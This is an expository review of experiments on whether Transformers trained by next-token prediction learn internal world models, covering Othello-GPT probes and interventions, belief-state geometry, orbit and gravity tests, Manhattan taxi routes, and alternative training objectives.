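Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of the tiles played, in order, with one token for each of the 60 playable tiles. The lists leave out the colours, the flips and which tiles are next to each other. Finding the legal moves requires knowing each disc's current colour, which may have changed many times since a player placed it.

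Othello-GPT is an 8-layer Transformer trained to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games. A program generated these games by choosing random legal moves, so the best prediction depends only on the current board and whose turn it is. On new games, the trained network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Li and colleagues tested whether a network could achieve this by storing games. They trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was only 0.02%. Some positions from the excluded games can also arise after a different first move, but the training games would have reached them through a different list of moves. Recalling stored lists therefore cannot explain the result.

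### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the network computes the state of the board by training probes to predict, from the activations at a given layer, whether each tile was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. They compared a linear probe, which computes only weighted sums of the activations, with a two-layer probe, which can also compute nonlinear functions of them. The table gives each probe's lowest error across all layers.

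| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an essential comparison because the moves determine the board exactly, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board on its own from any activations that preserve the moves. The two-layer probe could not do this on the untrained network, where it was barely better than the linear probe, so training must have put the board into a form that the two-layer probe could read.

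The championship column comes from a network trained on about 112,000 games between human players. Its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and its representation of the board was less accurate than that of the network trained on random games. The two networks had the same design and objective, but the championship network had less than a hundredth as much training data, and the players in its games were choosing moves to win.

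### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use that information to choose its moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the board represented in the activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match.

1. They gave the network the first part of a game and let it compute as far as the fourth layer.
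2. They chose one tile, such as E6, and adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe read that tile as black instead of white. This uses the same method as training, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone.
3. They put the altered activations back and let the network compute the next layer. This layer also draws on the unaltered activations from earlier moves, so it partly undid the change.
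4. They therefore made the change again at every later layer, up to the eighth, and then recorded the predicted moves.

Li and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were ten legal moves, for instance, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted as errors both the legal moves missing from that list and the illegal moves on it. Across 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

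The scoring compares the network's moves with the rules of the game, not with the probe. If the probe had picked up a pattern that the network does not use in its predictions, changing that pattern would have left the moves unchanged or scrambled them. The impossible positions are the strongest test because they never appear in the training games, so the network cannot have memorized which moves go with them.

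Li and colleagues used the same method to find which tiles a prediction depends on. They altered one tile at a time and measured how much the probability of a given move fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about good play. The two networks had the same design and prediction loss, but they computed their moves differently because their training games were different.

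### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". A follow-up by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) overturned this conclusion. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and the error fell below 10%, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025).

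The change matters because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players. Suppose an activation is high whenever the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move. A high value then means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. To recover the colour, a probe has to reverse its reading on every other move, which no weighted sum of the activations can do. The network does not need the colour, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent.

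Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared two kinds of linear probe on one 8-layer network. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were about 75% accurate at every layer. Probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" were 90.8% accurate at the first layer and 99.5% accurate from the sixth layer on. The earlier probes had failed because researchers trained them to predict color, which was not how the network encoded the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation.

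### Information that the network does not use

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, including one with a single layer and a single attention head (the component that gathers information from earlier tokens) that chose a legal move about 95% of the time. In one-layer networks, a linear probe could read much of the board, but altering that information did not change the predicted moves in the expected way. The same happened in the last two layers of the 8-layer network, even though the probes were most accurate there. These alterations worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

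Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in its middle layers and has already used it by the last layers. They suspect that the network relies on surface statistics for late moves, because few possibilities remain. When only a handful of tiles are empty, for example, any tile not yet in the list of moves is a reasonable guess.

A probe can succeed on the one-layer network even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. Many attention heads gather the moves of only one player, and these heads appear even in one-layer networks. Who placed a disc is a good guide to who owns it now, unless the disc has flipped, so a probe could build a fairly accurate board from this information. An intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, since the network might use a copy that the researchers left unchanged.

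In philosophical terms, carrying information is only one part of representing something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances.
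- The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A network can carry information about the board without using it. Even the untrained Othello network meets the condition about information, since a probe on its activations is wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". Testing the other conditions requires interventions. The interventions support those conditions in the middle layers of the 8-layer network, but there is no evidence that this information plays any causal role in the one-layer network.

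### Local rules and the full rules

Even if the network uses a board, it might compute that board with a patchwork of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes single neurons in the network with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. A neuron described this way might detect, for instance, that the latest move was on A4, that B4 was the opponent's and that C4 belongs to the player who moved, which together mean that B4 has just flipped. The paper checks the trees using probes for who owns a tile, whether the latest move flipped it and whether a player has just placed a disc there. According to its summary of earlier research, the network first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves.

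Someone who holds the looser version of the inference could call this a collection of heuristics, but the rules of Othello are themselves local. A move is legal if an unbroken run of the opponent's discs leads from the tile played, in some direction, to one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns on an 8 × 8 board, counting every playable tile, every direction and every distance at which the run could end. A network that checked all 960 would apply the full rule, although each check covers only part of one line.

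Local rules are therefore a weakness only if some are missing or wrong, and we can look for that in the errors. The 8-layer network seems to have few gaps, since 0.01% of its moves are illegal and it predicts accurately on impossible boards. The one-layer network makes an illegal move about one time in twenty, which fits rules that work in most positions. Both networks learned from the same objective on the same kind of game. Later researchers used transfer tests to examine the separate question of whether representing the board accurately also helps a network learn a new task about it.

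Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because a classifier can pick up misleading correlations, so they tried to show without probes that networks learn the board. They trained seven existing language model architectures on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When games were scarce, versions pretrained on ordinary language often did worse than versions trained from scratch. When the models had to produce two moves at once, the error rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to difficulty in planning ahead, but a model can choose a legal second move without planning if it updates the board after the first.

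They then looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, and the activations matched with an average similarity of 69% to 97%, depending on the pair. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker. The models they compared had seen only 20,000 games each, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. Networks that shared some simpler quantity, such as how many moves players had made, would also match to some extent. The comparison shows that the models have something in common, but not what it is or whether they use it.

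### A process that leaves the reader uncertain

In Othello the moves determine the board, but a reader of a text can usually only guess what its writer knows or wants. Shai and colleagues therefore trained networks on processes in which even an ideal reader stays uncertain and has to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

Their main example has three hidden states, A, B and C, each named after the token it favours. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It emits the current state's own token about 77% of the time and each of the others about 11% of the time. These probabilities determine the ideal beliefs about the hidden state.

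| Tokens read | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.67 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.76 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.35 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.50 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order, which matters because the later token is better evidence of the current state. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Reading an A moves every possible belief closer to the A corner, which squeezes the set of points into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Reading B or C does the same at the other corners. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on, so the points form a fractal.

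Shai and colleagues trained a 4-layer Transformer, with 64 activations per token at each layer, to predict the next token from up to ten tokens. They then computed the ideal belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to fit a single set of weights, the same for all inputs, that would turn the final layer's 64 activations into the belief state's three probabilities. When plotted, the predicted probabilities closely reproduced the fractal.

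A regression can sometimes impose a pattern on data, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and found the fractal in the other 80%, with a similar error. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the middle of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the lower the network's loss, the more closely its activations matched the ideal beliefs. A forced match is also implausible because the regression has only 195 adjustable numbers, while there are 88,572 sequences of one to ten tokens.

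This experiment alone provides little evidence about information beyond the next token. In this process, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A, and the same formula holds for B and C, so the correct next-token probabilities determine the belief state exactly. A network that predicts well must therefore have this information in its final layer, though not necessarily in a form that linear regression can read.

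### Belief states that give the same next token

To separate beliefs from next-token predictions, Shai and colleagues used their process in which every third bit is set by whether the two before it match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. Regression could not accurately recover the belief states from any single layer of this network, including the final one, but it could from the activations of all the layers combined.

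They then measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the network's representation. If the network encoded only its next prediction, these distances would follow the differences between next-token predictions. The distances matched those between ideal belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. For next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token, though these had faded by the final layer, as the theory allows.

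This result is a direct counterexample to the claim that a network trained to predict the next token represents only that prediction. It is less secure than the result for the three-state process, because the regression uses at least 256 activations from the combined layers and there are at most 2,046 sequences of one to ten bits, which makes a good fit easier to get by chance. Shai and colleagues describe shuffling and held-out controls only for the three-state process.

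They also did not change the belief states to see whether the predictions followed. They say they showed that the network represents belief states, but did not test whether it updates them by Bayes' rule. Piotrowski and colleagues came closer to the mechanism by comparing theory with the components of trained one-layer networks. For three-state processes, they predicted how much weight an attention head should give to each earlier token. In one case, theory predicted that the weight would be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, and the trained network's attention matched this closely. The head's weights hardly depended on which tokens it was reading. The prediction came from the process alone, so the match is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a probe.

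### Many hidden states at once

Othello has a vocabulary of 60 tokens and one hidden board, which affects every move in the training data. Human writing has many hidden states, each of which affects only some of the words. An ideal reader might need a probability for every combination of these states, which would be far more numbers than a network has activations.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token stood for one combination of the five outputs, and the data did not mark the separate parts. Since each process has three dimensions of hidden state, tracking all combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking the five beliefs separately takes only 10. By the end of training, the network used about 10 dimensions.

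They also made processes that were slightly entangled, so that tracking the parts separately would lose some accuracy. The networks still learned the separate version early in training, then slowly added dimensions that reduced the loss. This supports the sceptic's expectation that training finds simple approximations before better solutions, but here the simple approximation was itself a representation of the hidden states. As in the three-state process, each belief gave a different set of next-output probabilities, so the experiment does not test whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token.

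### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved this kind of test closer to language. Jerpelea had Google's Gemma-2-2B generate 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions, all unrelated to each other, which slightly changed the words it produced. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million weights on these documents alone and tested whether it had learned to follow the hidden direction.

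Each token gives about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the direction. An ideal reader who knows the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities identifies the active direction 76% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A linear probe on the new network identified it 58% of the time, and its estimate of the ideal belief state had an R² of 0.49.

The most informative comparison is with a control network, which Jerpelea trained on documents with the same eight directions, except that the direction jumped at random to any of the other seven instead of moving round the ring. On the original documents, the control still reached 52% accuracy and an R² of 0.41. Most of the probe's success therefore comes from recognising which direction is currently affecting the words, and only the small difference between the two networks can come from knowing how the hidden variable moves. That difference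 disappears at the start of each document, before the first switch, when knowing the ring does not help.

The ring also appeared in the network's average activations for the eight directions. Jerpelea tested how well these averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best. Jerpelea did not intervene on this structure, and calls the evidence for it correlational. The experiment shows that a network can pick up a faint hidden variable while learning ordinary text. But Jerpelea put the variable there, so the result does not show that networks track the hidden states that human writers produce.

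### Networks trained on real text

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pretrained on text, but controlled the hidden state through the prompt. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number came close to the true curve. Probes identified which of nine possible averages the numbers had, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

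When the average switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model quickly adjusted its predicted average. It also widened its predicted spread, which took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Its predictions depended on hundreds of earlier numbers, so a fixed table of short strings would not behave like this. This behavior is also a reasonable response to an uncertain change.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to shift the model's predicted average from 300 to 500 by changing its activations. Setting them to the midpoint of the straight line between the typical activations for 300 and 700 moved the average but made the spread far too wide. The activations for intermediate averages lie along a curve, and moving along that curve kept the spread much closer to the correct one. An intervention can therefore fail because it produces activations that the network never has in normal use,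 even when the researchers have found the right information.

These interventions were on the last layer, whose activations determine the output almost directly. They therefore show less about how the network uses its beliefs than Othello interventions that began halfway through the network. Lists of random numbers are also unusual text. Sarfati and colleagues chose them because the correct answer is known.

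In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states that a model might have learned from ordinary text, without choosing the hidden variable in advance. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A cluster of features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B was a candidate if its activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as belief states do. Thirteen clusters qualified.

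Such a shape can appear even if each feature marks a different kind of text and the model keeps no mixture of probabilities. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the cluster. It did in at least one of two tests for 5 of the 13 clusters, and in neither test for the three comparison clusters made from random groups of features. This difference is weak evidence because, if random clusters passed as often as the others, there would still be a 23% chance that all three failed.

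Only one cluster also responded to interventions in a way that supports the interpretation. Its three corners seemed to stand for writing in the first, second and third person. Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a corner and had another model judge whether the new text fitted that corner's description. The score was 0.42, but one of the random clusters scored 0.36, and the judge could rarely recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text.

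Levinson calls the results preliminary and says that confirming them would take datasets with reliable labels for such variables. Shai and colleagues had written the process themselves, so they could compare their small network with the ideal belief state after every token, but nobody has the correct probabilities of first, second and third person after each word of a web page.

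## Accurate predictors that did not learn the underlying rule

Experimenters found representations of hidden states in the Othello networks and in the networks trained on hidden processes, but a low prediction loss does not guarantee such a representation. In other experiments, networks predicted their data almost perfectly yet failed tests of the rule that generated it. These experiments are the best evidence a sceptic has, and they also show how the data and the objective can lead a network to learn something other than the rule.

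### Orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence lists 1,000 positions of a sun and its planets, recorded at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, so forecasting a planet's position became next-token prediction. On new solar systems, the model's predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

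Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then trained it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data, to five samples of its predictions. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. This formula leaves out distance and stays between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass, while the true force varies by a factor of more than a billion across the systems they simulated.

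The same program found Newton's law in all five samples when it was fitted to the predictions of a reference model given the true masses, positions and velocities. This model had no formula for gravity and predicted the force on a planet from the two most similar cases in its training data. The test therefore measures whether a predictor treats physically similar situations alike, and the network did not. The five formulas are probably failed attempts to fit the network's irregular predictions rather than laws stored inside it.

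The training data may explain part of the failure. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so the positions gave the network almost no information about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they divided each force by the largest one on the same orbit, which cancels the masses. In the search for formulas, they gave the network two true forces from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements reveal the masses. That network's formula was m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance. This force weakens with distance, but not as Newton's does.

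### Extending a small dataset

Vafa and colleagues also designed a general test of how a network generalises from a few new examples. The test does not depend on finding a formula.

1. They label each hidden state 0 or 1 at random and choose 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
2. They train a copy of the pretrained network on these 100 examples.
3. The copy then labels sequences that it has not seen.
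4. They repeat this 100 times with new random labels and compare how the copies treated each pair of sequences.

If a network builds on the hidden state, it should always give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state. The bias towards respecting state measures this. Labels for sequences that lead to different states should agree only by coincidence, and the bias towards distinguishing state measures that. Both scores run from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect). A network that gives every sequence the same label scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so a high value on one score alone is weak evidence that the network builds on the hidden state.

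The simplest test case is a walker on a line with five positions. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay", and the walker cannot step off either end. The table shows the results for a Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on this task and on Othello.

| Task and network | Respects state, untrained | Respects state, pretrained | Distinguishes state, untrained | Distinguishes state, pretrained |
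|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Othello, Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

After pretraining, all four networks chose a legal move at least 99.6% of the time. The LSTM scored better on the line, as we would expect of a recurrent network from the theory of belief states. In Othello, pretraining did not improve the Transformer at respecting state and made it worse at distinguishing state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as a starting point for new tasks.

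### States with the same legal moves

In the line example, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a predictor can give the correct next-token probabilities without telling them apart. Vafa and colleagues suspected that pretrained networks group together states with the same legal next tokens. They split the pairs of different states by whether the two states had the same legal next tokens, then calculated the score for distinguishing state separately for each set of pairs.

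The Transformer scored 0.63 on the line task when the legal moves were the same and 0.71 when they differed. In Othello, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. All five network designs tested showed the same pattern on both tasks. After further training to reproduce the Othello board, a pretrained network often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

Here the objective does affect what the network learns, which is evidence for a weak version of the inference. The effect is only partial, since 0.46 is well above zero. The result also fits Shai and colleagues' finding that distinctions not needed to predict the next token fade by the final layer. If the fine-tuned network computes its new labels from that layer, as is usual, the test may miss distinctions that exist in earlier layers.

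### A street map from taxi routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a game's rules. In one version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh proposes only legal moves in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. Getting nearly every case right therefore does not mean that a predictor has recovered nearly all the rules. The paper also proves that a predictor whose next tokens are legal in every possible case has recovered all of them.

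Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used Manhattan's street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the compass directions between them. They trained separate Transformers on different kinds of routes, including shortest routes and random walks. They then compared pairs of routes, checking whether the Transformer allowed the same continuations when the current intersection and destination were the same, and different continuations when they were not.

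| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Same continuations after routes to the same state | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds continuations that separate different states | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when 1% of turns are random detours | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time for new pairs of start and destination. But when one turn in ten was a detour, it reached the destination less than 10% of the time. The network trained on random walks handled frequent detours, yet the map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes corrupted with random errors at the network's error rate.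 That map was much closer to Manhattan's, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

When two routes lead to the same state, the pair scores zero if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not after the other. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1%, so a pair scores zero if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. The failure on detours also reflects the training data, because shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a detour.

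The same kind of test gave a better result for one Othello network. Trained on random legal games, it did well on both kinds of pair and kept producing legal games after detours, while a network trained on championship games did badly. As with the taxi routes, training on more varied data with the same objective produced a better model of the rules.

### Finding a path through a graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task in which the objective itself hinders learning. Several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The input lists all the links in random order, then names the centre and the far end of one arm. The network has to output the points along that arm, starting from the centre.

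The easiest way to find the path from the centre to the end of an arm is to start at the end and trace the links back, because each point has only one link leading inwards. The network has to do this before it produces the first step, since that step determines the arm. But during training, the network receives the correct earlier points when it predicts each later one. After the first step, it needs only to find the link that starts at the previous point and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

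Once the network has learned the cheat, the later points no longer teach it to plan, so it can learn planning only from the first step. It predicts that step correctly only if every operation in its backward search is correct. If the search takes five operations and the network could learn ten candidates for each, only one of 100,000 combinations succeeds. A nearly correct combination predicts the first step no better than a wrong one, so training cannot reach the solution gradually.

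The networks, which included both Transformers and Mamba, a different network design, learned 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm only as often as by guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a wrong first step, they followed the wrong arm to its end almost every time. On a new graph with five arms, a network that guesses evenly has a loss of 2.32 bits on the first step, whereas an ideal predictor has none. Unlike the orbit network, which had a very low loss but lacked the law, the path network never reached a low loss on the token that required planning.

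Writing the same path backwards made the task learnable with the same next-token prediction objective, even for networks trained from scratch, because every step became a simple look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct earlier points, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the network could not fit even its training data.

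### Kepler's ellipses

Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions from the shapes of orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes by a force. A network that worked in Kepler's way would predict orbits accurately without using shallow statistics, but it would fail every test of force. The simulation by Vafa and colleagues gives each sun or planet 49 million possible positions, which makes about 2.4 quadrillion pairs of successive positions. The training data contain only 10 billion positions, so no lookup table could cover new systems. Vafa and colleagues generated each trajectory by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time, rather than by simulating forces step by step. For a single planet and its sun, this is equivalent to applying Newton's law.

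In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the orbit study and attributed its result to its tokens. The network represents each of the 7,000 bins with a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data which bins are close together in space. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the bins' coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of the bins, a network cannot accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

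Liu and colleagues then trained small Transformers on continuous coordinates, so the models predicted the next position as numbers instead of tokens. They added noise to the inputs to make long forecasts stable. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The longer context gave more accurate forecasts, so learning the ellipse works better for predicting orbits than learning the force.

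The evidence for the force is weaker than the figure of 0.999 suggests. The next position is approximately twice the current one minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions has nearly computed the acceleration. Probes also need careful controls. In a simulation, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that a linear probe could read the hidden variables from a wide untrained network as well as from a trained one, so an R² of 0.9 may mean little.

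Liu and colleagues say their ellipse-fitting networks effectively memorise the training distribution. This seems too harsh, since a network that fits an ellipse to a new planet's positions can forecast its orbit without having stored it. Their suggestion that such a network would fail in situations unlike its training data is more plausible. For example, fitting an ellipse would not predict the path of a planet moving between two suns, though Newton's law would still apply.

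Nobody has shown that the original orbit network fits ellipses. The experiments rule out a table of short strings, but the network may still combine many rules that each work for some orbits, as the looser version of step 3 would predict.

### Representing a state and reusing it

A fine-tuning test measures what a network can do after a small amount of further training, not what it represents. Interventions on Othello-GPT showed that it used its internal representation of the board to choose moves. A network could do this and still use a shortcut instead when fine-tuned on 100 arbitrary labels.

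Vafa and colleagues' additional Othello tests support this. They trained networks to report which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. Pretraining raised accuracy on all three tasks for all five network designs. The Transformer's accuracy on the first task rose from 75% to 96%. Next-token training had evidently taught the networks something reusable about the board, even though it did not improve the Transformer's two scores.

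The paper states that networks with better scores also did better on these tasks, and reports correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between score and accuracy, without signs. The correlations recalculated from the paper's results for all ten networks, pretrained and untrained, have the same sizes but are negative. Networks with higher combined scores did worse, mainly because pretraining improved accuracy on the new tasks while lowering the combined score in four of the five designs. The scores are therefore a poor guide, at least in Othello, to what a network can reuse. They also came from 210 ten-move openings that all reached the same board, which is a narrow sample of the game.

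This does not change the result for the orbit network, which failed on the force itself, the quantity a physicist would most want it to reuse. The fine-tuning test also avoids a weakness of probes, because it depends only on whether two sequences lead to the same state, not on whether the network records discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

A network's representations are nevertheless related to what it can reuse. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained Transformers on Rubik's Cubes and had some of them predict the state of the cube as well as the next action. Probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from these networks. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, probe accuracy strongly predicted how much the networks improved in a later stage of reinforcement learning.

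### Predicting more than the next token

If the next-token objective is part of the reason models fail to learn the underlying rule, changing it should help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) kept the next-token loss and added a second, for which a small extra network must predict the main network's final activations at the next position from its current final activations and the next token. They prove that a network that does both tasks perfectly must hold a full belief state at each position, which next-token prediction alone does not require of a Transformer.

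On the Manhattan random walks, their ordinary next-token network allowed the same continuations for 65% of pairs of routes to the same state, compared with 50% in the original study. They trained it for six passes through the data because performance had not levelled off after one, so insufficient training may explain part of the original failure. Adding the extra objective raised the figure to 71%, and raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95% when three quarters of the turns were random detours. On the star-shaped graphs, where next-token training had done no better than guessing, a network trained with the extra objective solved nearly every new example.

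Training a model to predict several tokens at once can teach it false steps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model that also predicts two steps ahead learns that C and D both lead to E and starts to treat them alike. It then gives more weight to going from A to D, a step that never occurs in the data. In larger tests, this training made the model's activations more alike for situations with a common future. Zhong and colleagues reduced the invalid steps by adding a loss that ties the predictions to the activations at the later positions.

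In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, in which actions lead from one state to another and obey a rule, such as "right" always undoing "left". They left some steps out of the training data, but these could be worked out from the rule and the remaining steps. Networks trained to predict each state in turn learned the steps in the training data but did no better than chance on the missing ones. When the researchers hid the intermediate states from the input, so that the network had to work out the combined result of two actions, accuracy averaged 96% for three kinds of rule. Neither method worked for rules of the kind "repeating an action three times returns you to the start".

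### From specialised networks to human text

Learning the force law helps a network trained on orbits only to the extent that it improves predictions of the next position. Knowing Newton's law would also help a language model predict the physics textbooks and worked exercises in its training text, which the orbit network never saw. The orbit results are therefore evidence against the claim that a network that predicts well has always learned the underlying rule, but they are weak evidence about which rules a language model has learned.

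Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true force values at ten of them, then asked for the other values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training text surely contains Newton's law many times, so they had probably learned the law but failed to recognise that it applied, or to carry out hundreds of calculations. Failing to use a known rule would still matter to users.

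The taxi study also tested language models on a puzzle in which a series of statements narrows down how three people are seated in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements settled the arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 allowed the same further statements after both sets in only 21% of such pairs. The best of eight models reached 53%. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models, but they do show that a correct final answer is weak evidence that a model tracked the state consistently along the way.

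Changing the objective has so far helped networks trained on ordinary text less. Teoh and colleagues pretrained networks with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The best version of their method averaged 59.2% on standard multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for plain next-token prediction, and its next-token loss was slightly higher. These networks are small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions may not need the kind of planning the star-shaped graphs require.

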